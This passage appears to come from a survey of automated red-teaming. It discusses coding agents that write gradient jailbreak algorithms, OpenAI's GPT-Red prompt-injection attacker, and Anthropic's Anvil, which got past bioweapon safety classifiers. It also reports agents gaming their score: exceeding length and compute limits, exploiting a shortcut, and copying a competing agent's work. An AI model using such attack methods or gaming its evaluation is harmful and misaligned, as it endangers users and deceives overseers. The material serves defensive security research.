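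## Coding agents that write attack algorithms

In AgenticRed, GPT-5 wrote programs that told another language model what to send to the target. A coding agent can also write the gradient search itself.

### Breaking image defences in 2025

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this skill, gave agents the code of 75 defences meant to keep image classifiers accurate when someone slightly alters an image to fool them. The agent had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion.

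Of the 75 defences, 51 came from public research code and 24 were exercises from a self-study course, in which known defences had been rewritten to be easy to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defences from research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. The benchmark's best scores, 75% and 21%, are often reported together, but they come from different models.

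The agents mostly failed before they reached the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, computed useful gradients for 22, and completed the attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so money was not the obstacle.

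The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has newer scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of several agents broke 37% and 87%. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

### The loop

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between agents and gradient search. Its method follows "autoresearch", a pattern published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program, runs it and uses the score to choose the next edit. (Alexander Panfilov also led the study of attacker and target ability.)

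Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It started with working code and scores for 33 published attack methods, most of them derived from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In each round it read the results so far, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it on rented processors and recorded what to try next. The score was the token-forcing loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely to produce a chosen output. Every algorithm was allowed the same amount of computation and the same number of added tokens, so it could improve the score only by searching more effectively.

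This setting is much easier for an agent than AutoAdvExBench. The researchers had already got the target and all 33 methods running, the stage at which Carlini's agents usually failed. Claudini therefore tests whether an agent can improve an attack once people have prepared everything it needs.

### An open safeguard model

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI classifier that labels a message safe or unsafe according to a safety policy it is given. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled a harmful message safe. The agent practised on a single harmful request. The researchers then ran its algorithms on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a fresh search for each.

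| Method | Loss on practice request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, the best existing method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| TAO, an existing method | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The existing methods had the lowest loss on the practice request and the highest on the new ones, so loss on one request was a poor guide to how good a method was. The agent's second run, which started without access to the first, produced a very different algorithm that succeeded about as often, so it is unlikely that the agent just had one lucky idea.

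For each run, Panfilov and colleagues reported the version with the highest success rate on these same 40 requests, which tends to favour lucky versions. With 40 requests, a true rate of 70% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. But the best existing method was also chosen as the best of 33, and the 13-request gap between it and the agent's second run is too large to be mostly luck. An appendix lists a 40% success rate for the first run's algorithm, while the main results list 75%. The lower figure looks like a leftover from the paper's first version.

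The 80% applies to the classifier alone, and only when the attacker has its weights.

### Comparison with automatic tuning

An agent that spends days adjusting published methods might beat them only because nobody had tuned them properly. Panfilov and colleagues checked this with Optuna, a program that tunes a method's numerical settings by using past results to choose which to try next. They gave Optuna 100 trials on each of the 25 best existing methods, or 2,500 in all, compared with the agent's 100.

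The task was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A random sequence has no meaning that an algorithm could exploit, so success depends on the quality of the search. Optuna's best loss on the practice sequences was 1.41. The agent beat that with its sixth version, and its 82nd reached 0.12. If these losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the model typically gave each required token a probability of about 24% in Optuna's best trial and 89% in the agent's.

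Optuna also overfitted. Its loss on the practice sequences kept falling while its loss on new sequences stopped improving, whereas most of the agent's gains carried over to the new ones. The next table gives the loss on new sequences for five models, including two (the last two listed) that the agent never worked with.

| Target model | Best existing method, untuned | Best existing method, tuned by Optuna | Agent's 82nd version |
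|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The middle columns show the result of whichever existing method did best on each model, which is a harder baseline to beat than any single method. The best single tuned method averaged 2.51 across the five models, compared with 1.85 for the agent's algorithm. But the agent's lead comes almost entirely from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. On Llama 2, its algorithm did worse than untuned Greedy Coordinate Gradient (4.15), even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma 2, the best result came from an untuned published method that the agent had used as a component.

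The comparison may be flawed, because Optuna tuned the methods on Qwen alone while the agent moved on to Llama 2 and Gemma 7B whenever its progress stalled. This probably made little difference, because the agent's 15th version, which it wrote while still working only with Qwen, already averaged 1.88.

More importantly, Optuna could change only the settings of one method at a time, while the agent could take methods apart and combine them. The experiment is good evidence that changing the program helps more than changing its settings, but weaker evidence that this requires a language model's judgement. Including a simple program that combined parts of the 33 methods at random and kept the best combinations would have helped test that.

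### A model trained to resist prompt injection

Panfilov and colleagues then used the algorithms that agents had developed on random tokens, without further development, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025) made this model by giving Meta's Llama 3.3 70B additional training. Each training example contained a user's instruction, material to work on and a second instruction hidden in that material. The training rewarded the model for preferring an answer to the user's instruction over an answer to the hidden one.

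In an earlier version of the defence, the hidden instruction always came at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's request. Placing about half of the hidden instructions at the beginning raised the model's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The defence worked well against fixed attacks. It cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues called it "an initial step" and not a solution.

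Panfilov and colleagues tested the attacks on 50 AlpacaFarm instructions. An attack succeeded if it made the model output one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best algorithms from Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.6 succeeded on all 50, compared with 82% for the best method tuned by Optuna. On the smaller 8B version of the defended model, the success rates were 92% for Kimi's algorithm and 84% for Opus's.

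The result is stronger evidence about the attack algorithms than about the defence, which was already known to be weak against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% on a different test, and the tuned method reached 82% without an agent. The agents added an algorithm that broke a specially trained model, though nobody had adapted the algorithm to that model. However, Meta-SecAlign belongs to the Llama 3 family, where the agent's algorithms also did unusually well on random tokens, so a defence built on Llama 2 might have fared better.

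The 100% success rate may also be too high for a real attack. The algorithm chose tokens directly, and the researchers tested those tokens without converting them to text and back. An attacker who plants text on a web page controls only the text, which the model may split into different tokens, so some of the attacks might fail. The researchers also ran the 70B model in a compressed form to save memory. Each of the 50 attacks needed its own search, which would take nearly three hours with a budget of 10¹⁸ operations and a processor that performs 10¹⁴ a second.

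### What the library of methods contributed

To find out how much the agents relied on earlier human work, Panfilov and colleagues ran the loop again with only Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a starting point. The agents could still use the internet. Opus 4.6's best loss on the practice sequences rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

Opus's score of 2.12 was better than the 3.78 that the strongest published method reached without tuning, but worse than Optuna's best. Opus reached that score partly by finding another published method online and downloading a small model that the method required. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had been given. Neither run therefore shows what an agent could invent without access to the research literature.

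In AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, a better attacker model seemed to help more than additional strategies did, but every attacker already had a reasonable stock of strategies. Claudini compares 33 methods with one, and its methods are working code, which takes far more effort to produce than a written description of a strategy.

### Four agents compared

Panfilov and colleagues ran the random-token task with four agents, all starting from the full library. The table gives losses on Qwen 2.5 7B.

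| Agent or method | Loss on practice sequences | Loss on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, leaving out a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6 did as well as Opus 4.6, so at least one model with public weights could match a leading closed model at this work. GPT-5.5 beat the tuned method only slightly on new sequences, and GLM-5.1, another open model, did not beat it. GPT-5.5 often wrote programs that switched between several methods as the loss fell, while Opus and Kimi merged methods more thoroughly.

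These differences may not all be due to the models, because they ran in different coding tools. Opus ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode. Each agent also had only one run, so some of the differences could be due to luck, although the gap between the top two and the others is wide.

Opus and Kimi independently combined the same two published methods, and their algorithms differed only in a few settings. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this combination is a local optimum, which no small change would improve even though a better algorithm may exist. If so, running more agents on the same library might mostly produce the same algorithm again.

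### Gaming the score

Agents that work towards a score can raise it without doing the job the score is meant to measure. In the first run against the safeguard model, Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and starting each search from the best string of the previous one, which in effect removed the limit on computation. The practice loss fell to 0.03, but these versions did not do well on new requests.

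GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The attack string was longer than the sequence it had to produce, so the agent put the required sequence into the starting input. This was within the rules and produced the lowest loss of any agent, 0.04 on new sequences. Testing on new sequences could not expose the shortcut, because it worked equally well on all of them. On Meta-SecAlign, the attack that used the shortcut did worse than the best method tuned by Optuna. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

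In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was competing for the same processors. It read the Claude agent's solutions and began to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

The problem also arises outside attack research. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly et al. (2026) ran a similar loop on recordings of Quran recitation. They note that users of such loops regard gaming of the validation score as the main weakness. Mao and colleagues use the same kind of loop in their system of stored explanations, and they had their critic model look for such gaming.

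Gaming is mainly a problem for people who use agents to measure something. A criminal would happily exceed the researchers' limit on string length if the longer string worked. But an attacker also wastes time and money if an agent improves a score that no longer tracks real success, as happened on the safeguard model. Someone has to notice when this happens, as the researchers did in Claudini.

### How much was new, and what it cost

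Panfilov and colleagues saw no "fundamental algorithmic novelty" in the agents' algorithms. Most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods, and most of their versions changed only settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search improving again.

Claudini nevertheless calls the result a lower bound on what research agents can do. Its agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas and look at where an attack fails. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.6. The argument is reasonable for tasks like this one, where the agent has a good library and a score that reflects every small improvement. It is less convincing for the problem AISI's researchers faced, where the classifier returned only yes or no and the hard part was finding any signal to follow. Claudini did not test whether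 an agent could invent an attack under those conditions.

The agents themselves were cheap, because the researchers used ordinary subscriptions priced at $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for OpenCode. Each run used five processors at once. GPT-5.5's experiments took about 19 minutes each, so 100 of them would take about 32 hours, or 160 processor-hours, and cost about $320 at $2 per processor-hour.

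This leaves out the work of collecting 33 methods, adapting them to one task, building the test and watching for cheating. The researchers have published their code, so the next user would not have to repeat most of it. The agent saves a lot of skilled time if the alternative is a specialist spending weeks combining and tuning methods, but an attacker who downloads the finished algorithms doesn't need an agent.

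### A minimum test for new defences

Panfilov and colleagues argue that researchers should treat attacks from such a loop as the minimum test for any new defence, and should not believe claims that a defence is robust if it fails. This would greatly reduce the effort needed for adaptive attacks, which until now have required an expert willing to spend time on somebody else's defence.

If a coding agent's attack breaks a defence, that is strong evidence against the defence, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the agent may only have been weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect, reports that an automated attack tool hardly improved on the original attacks in AgentDojo. The paper leaves this test out of its results because it put too little pressure on the defence, and says that a broader evaluation would need stronger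 attacks.

Claudini's results illustrate the risk. A tester who used GLM-5.1, or who started Opus 4.6 without the library, would have got a worse attack than Optuna produces. A useful report would therefore state the agent, its starting library, the number of experiments and the computing budget, and would show that the same set-up can break a defence known to be weak.

Testing some defences also requires a different kind of attack. A gradient search can make a model try to send a stolen file, but it cannot change a fixed rule outside the model that forbids sending files. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for such rules. The attacker knows the rules and tries to falsify the labels that mark where information came from and to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The test also records how often the system asks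 for approval and how many ordinary tasks it still completes.

### Attacks without the weights

Claudini's algorithms need gradients, so an attacker cannot run them on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.5. The algorithm that transferred to Meta-SecAlign still needed that model's weights to find each attack string.

A closed service could still be exposed if it used an open classifier. An attacker could download GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, search privately for a string that gets past it, and send the service only the finished attempt. The developer would then see very few suspicious queries, and account bans would do little to hinder the attacker. The attack might fail if the developer had retrained the classifier or given it a different policy, and the main model would also have to answer the prompt with the string in it.

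Agents can also write attack programs that need only the target's replies. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrite a program that produces jailbreaks, with three judge models from different companies scoring the results. To see which kinds of change mattered, they gave the agent three levels of freedom against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 of 30 rounds, average success was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add written strategies, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. This agrees with the Optuna comparison, but each level had only one run, and the best single rounds of the two freer versions were close, at 83% and 85%.

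Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15 hours on two further runs and turned each into a set of 200 jailbreaks. The first set succeeded an average of 40% of the time on five models the agent had not practised on, which was 17 percentage points more than the best existing collection. The lead falls to about eight points without GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to two models the agent had practised on. The existing collections were fixed lists, so the comparison does not show that the agent would beat another adaptive attack.

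The agent built the second set of jailbreaks by practising against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which have stronger safeguards. These jailbreaks succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, where no existing collection exceeded 1.4%, and 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not practised on. Although every jailbreak in the set had worked at least once during the search, an attacker with the whole set should still expect most attempts on these models to fail.

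## GPT-Red, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attack agent built mainly to write prompt injections and trained by reinforcement learning. This training updated GPT-Red's weights, whereas the coding agents that rewrote attack programs kept the same weights throughout. After a hundred experiments, everything Claude Opus 4.6 had learned was in its notes and code.

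OpenAI had been working towards such a model since at least 2024. According to OpenAI, automated red-teamers at that time tended to either repeat known attacks or produce new ones that failed. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues looked for attacks that were both varied and successful. Prompt injections were especially hard to automate because an attacker can have almost any goal, so no single judge could score every attempt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning for its browser agent. GPT-Red covers more kinds of task, including email, documents, web searches and coding.

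### How self-play works

GPT-Red trained by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models it attacked learned at the same time. Each round had four steps:

1. The training program chose a defender model, an ordinary task for it, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to a stranger. It also chose a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result or one email.
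2. GPT-Red drafted an injection, tried it on the defender, read what happened and revised it.
3. GPT-Red submitted a final version. The program checked that this version followed the rules, inserted it and let the defender carry on with the task.
4. The program rewarded both models according to the outcome and updated their weights.

GPT-Red earned a reward only when the defender did what the injection asked and the injection changed only text that a real outsider might control. The defenders earned a reward only if they both resisted the injection and finished the user's task. Without the second requirement, a defender could have won every round by ignoring its email.

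OpenAI used many defenders because, in trial runs, an attacker that trained against only one usually settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, its attacks on one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Freezing the defender while the attacker trained also gave worse results, because the attacker became good at beating that defender but not others.

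GPT-Red had black-box access to the defender, but with more information than most outside attackers would have. It saw the user's latest message and the text it was replacing, and after a test it could sometimes read everything the defender had done. It often received the defender's token probabilities as well.

### Scale and secrecy

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series and was the largest published run of its kind for safety. Very few organisations could afford to repeat it, but the researchers who trained Qwen3-8B to attack showed that a far smaller run can also help.

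OpenAI has kept the model internal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reported that the company considers it too dangerous to give anyone else access. OpenAI's blog post, *GPT-Red*, says more mildly that separating the model from the ones it deploys keeps GPT-Red's malicious abilities away from attackers. For now, GPT-Red does not make attacks cheaper for outsiders. Its results are evidence of what a rival with a frontier model and a large budget could build, but outside researchers can't rerun the tests.

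### The comparison with people

In OpenAI's best-known result, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for attacks by people. The scenarios came from a replica of the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

The 13% is more likely the success rate of a typical human attack than the share of scenarios that the participants broke as a group. The paper describes the comparison in terms of average success rates. In the original competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the fewest scenarios, 13 out of 37 (35%), so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced. The success rate of a typical attack is a much lower standard than the combined results of several hundred people.

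OpenAI does not report giving the two sides equal time, attempts or incentives, and the known conditions differ in several ways:

- **Effort.** The competition lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes, or about $86 per participant. People could choose which models to attack, without knowing their names. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and drew fewer attempts than any other model.
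- **Feedback.** Participants could see the target's replies before they submitted an attack for judging. GPT-Red could also get scores from judge models, and it could write code to test many variants at once.
- **Concealment.** Most scenarios also required people to hide the harmful action from the user. For the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed the test on the agent's reply. If OpenAI's replica scored only the action, that alone could have made success two to four times as common.

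The 84% is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but the gap between 84% and 13% does not measure its advantage over an expert with the same tools. OpenAI adds that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-5.5, an ordinary commercial model, had about the same average success rate as human competitors when it wrote a single injection without testing it on the target, even though the competitors had been able to test their attacks first. This less publicised result may be better evidence of how much skill an attacker needs. However, the competition was open to beginners, so a typical competitor was not necessarily an expert.

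### What the training added

Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, comparing the two helps separate the effect of attack training from that of general ability. When GPT-5.5 could test its injections on the target, its success rate rose well above that of the human attackers, so being able to test explains part of GPT-Red's lead over them. With the same number of tests, GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5, and it also tended to run more tests when it could.

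OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft scenarios absent from GPT-Red's training. The target was Codex CLI, a coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what it learned in one to the others. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks with the same number of tokens.

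The sample is small, with ten scenarios and three runs per attacker. GPT-5.5 also still had its safety training, which can make an attacker refuse, so some of GPT-Red's lead could come from greater willingness to attack. But GPT-5.5 made progress on the easy scenarios, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If most of the lead comes from skill, it is further evidence that exam scores can fail to reflect an attacker's strength.

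OpenAI's experiment with an attacker that had no attack training also measured the value of feedback. For the same number of queries, revising one attack succeeded more often than making separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is better evidence that feedback helps than AgenticRed's early trial, because OpenAI kept the attacker model the same.

### Attacking a vending machine

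The most realistic test involved Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Customers talk to Vendy on Slack, and it sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting Vendy to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

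The test matters because GPT-Red searched for attacks in the simulation, so monitoring the live system would have caught little of that work. But OpenAI supplied the simulation, and an outsider would first have to build a good one. Nobody tried the same attack without GPT-Red, so the test cannot show whether the machine was hard to fool.

### Training GPT-5.6 to resist

OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly for defense. It included attacks generated by GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red on several previous models. The table shows how often different attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6. Direct injections come from the user, and indirect ones come from material the model reads.

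| Attack | Success on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections | 0.05% of queries |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | 3.77% of queries |
| A class of direct injection found by an early GPT-Red | under 10% |
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks, and attacks on unfamiliar kinds of task | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Fixed attacks through search results and function calls | 9.0% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |

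The improvement over earlier models is large. The class of direct injection in the third row succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and the fixed attacks in the fifth row succeeded 30.3% of the time against GPT-5.4. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

Many of the direct tests behind the 0.05% success rate involve simple rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, so a failure is seldom harmful in itself. The rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, including GPT-Red's rough drafts, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. The stored attacks in the fourth row had much higher success rates partly because the researchers chose some of them for their strength.

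Indirect injections matter more for agents that handle other people's email and files. They succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest of the three models. Sol, the flagship, was slightly easier to attack this way than the two smaller models, the reverse of the order in the Claude family in Dziemian's competition. These tests left out the safeguards around the model in a real product, so real attackers should succeed less often.

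### From one try to a thousand

The repeated-attempt formula turns these rates into the chance of at least one success, provided that the tries are independent.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (direct) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 3.77% (indirect) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A direct attacker would need about 6,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, and an indirect attacker about 78.

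In practice, tries are not independent, and the real chance of success will be lower if GPT-5.6's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose it never fails in 199 scenarios out of 200 and fails 10% of the time in the remaining one. The average failure rate is still 0.05%, but a thousand tries at one randomly chosen scenario would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% if tries were independent.

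Dependence between tries can also raise the chance of at least one success, but only slightly if the average rate stays the same. A thousand tries at 0.05% produce half a success on average, so that chance cannot exceed 50%. To do better, an attacker needs a higher average rate than GPT-Red had, which it might achieve by learning over a longer period or by using a method that GPT-5.6 has not trained against. GPT-Red was already learning from its failures during the test, so the 0.05% includes some of that benefit.

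The number of tries an attacker gets also depends on how the attack arrives. Somebody who sends a thousand direct injections has to use accounts that OpenAI can monitor. An indirect attacker can put different injections on many web pages and wait for agents to read them. OpenAI may find it harder to connect these attempts because they come through the accounts of unrelated victims. But the attacker usually can't see why an injection failed, so the success rate would probably be below GPT-Red's 3.77%.

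### Whether the resistance carries over to other attackers

A model trained against one attacker might learn only to recognise that attacker's usual methods. OpenAI tried to rule this out by withholding some attacks and tasks from GPT-5.6's training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so the training partly carried over to new tasks and stronger attacks. However, GPT-Red wrote all the attacks, so the tests did not measure resistance to other attackers.

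Resistance to attacks written by people is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 withstood every human attack replayed from Dziemian's competition, apart from one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success. But those attacks dated from 2025 and were not tailored to the new model. Claude Opus 4.5 had already resisted 97.5% of a similar set of replayed attacks, so the test was not very demanding for a strong model. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote while playing an online game.

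There is some reason to expect the training to help against human attackers, because GPT-Red often attacks in similar ways. Constantin reports that OpenAI's team had never seen the class of direct injection that an early GPT-Red found, but participants in Dziemian's competition made about 13,900 attempts with attacks of that class in late 2025. The class had the highest success rate of the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues catalogued, though only 4.3% of attempts succeeded. GPT-Red may have found a far more effective version of an idea that people already had.

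The case is weaker for attacks less like GPT-Red's. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's jailbreak test, in which attackers adapt over several turns. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks with several turns, so GPT-5.6 could learn less about them from its attacks. OpenAI did not test GPT-5.6 against gradient search, which the paper treats as a separate and complementary approach.

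It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways and OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. A smaller controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained similar defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out from training. This supports the method, but a small experiment cannot show how much the method improved GPT-5.6.

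TechRepublic pointed out in August 2026 that the published results came from OpenAI's own tests and that independent testing was still needed. Some of OpenAI's other tests are too easy to show improvement. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the version released that month, reports a perfect score on an older set of injections, but GPT-5.5 Instant had also scored perfectly. GPT-6 Astra's high prompt-injection score also comes from OpenAI's own tests. A more informative test would give an unrelated attack agent the same number of queries against GPT-5.6 and an older model, and check whether its success fell as sharply as GPT-Red's.

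GPT-Red has continued to find new kinds of attack. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist these attacks. Outside commentators recommended that companies also limit which agents can write files or send messages, which would slow the spread even if the training failed.

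## Anvil, an attack agent tested against human experts

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with entrants in an open competition, some of whom may have been beginners. Anthropic compared its own attack agent, Anvil, with hired experts and bounty hunters on the safeguards around its current models. Both groups had struggled with those safeguards, but Anvil got past them in hours or days.

The results Anthropic published in November 2026 cover biological weapons, cybersecurity and leaks of a model's hidden reasoning. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's post, gives detailed figures for all three. Its main biology result matches the one in Anthropic's own *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The cybersecurity and leak figures are second-hand, so they are a little less certain.

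### The human record

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that human red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That version also blocked many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive one and, in February 2025, invited the public to attack it in a challenge with eight levels.

This time, some participants broke through the safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 chat messages, and that four winning teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The other two needed several different jailbreaks. Participants spent a combined 3,700 hours, or about 900 hours of total effort per winning team.

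By 2026 Anthropic had redesigned its classifiers, and people were finding far fewer jailbreaks. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In cybersecurity, two outside expert teams spent over 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but neither found a universal jailbreak.

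Better classifiers probably explain much of this, but the bounty hunters also spent little time on the task. Together they worked 430 hours over seven weeks, or about 61 hours a week, roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees. The public challenge drew more than eight times as many hours in total.

Slow testing is a problem for a developer even when the testers are good. Anthropic points out that a developer has only hours or days to test a model's safeguards before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months on the model afterward.

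### An attacker built from Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. It counted the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions at once. In each session, Claude attacks a guarded model, reads the replies and adjusts its next attempt. Researchers can give it strategies to start from. Anvil grew out of Anthropic's earlier Investigator Agent. It relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning and skill with tools, which makes it more like Hagendorff's off-the-shelf attackers than GPT-Red, though it has a far stronger model and much better tools than Hagendorff's attackers.

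### Biological weapons

Anthropic ran Anvil against three generations of production classifiers, using the same eight questions it had used in bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best one anyone had submitted in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, and an equally severe one in the other. This took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

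This is a harder standard than GPT-Red's, because Anvil had to beat the best human submission, while GPT-Red only had to beat an average success rate. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when Anthropic compared equal numbers of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more attempts.

It is less clear how much more severe they were. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks of Fable 5, it noted that developers and governments have no agreed framework for severity. A win in one of the 24 pairs could mean a far more dangerous answer or one that was slightly more complete. Anthropic also set the goal, built the agent and judged the outcome.

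The 24 to 48 hours are clock time, and Anvil runs sessions in parallel. If it had run twenty sessions at once for two days, it would have used 960 session-hours, more than twice the 430 hours that people spent in one bounty. Clock time matters most to a developer with a release date, while an attacker would care more about the cost of running all those sessions.

Anthropic also compared three universal jailbreaks that Anvil had found with the best two from the latest bounty, in which people had submitted only a few candidates. Anvil's were more severe, both on average and in the worst case. Five jailbreaks are too few to say how large the advantage is, but Anvil did find universal jailbreaks for classifiers that people had struggled to break.

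### What only people found

Anvil was stronger than the bounty hunters but used a narrower range of approaches. Anthropic sampled attack records from both, had Claude summarise the approach in each, and grouped the approaches into 54 types. The bounty hunters' records covered 48 types and Anvil's covered 36, with 30 types appearing in both.

Anvil had a higher average score than the human experts on 21 of the 30 attack types that both used. The types that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used. The attacks Anvil missed were therefore mostly fairly weak, but they could still include a few strong ones, and a real attacker needs only one strong attack.

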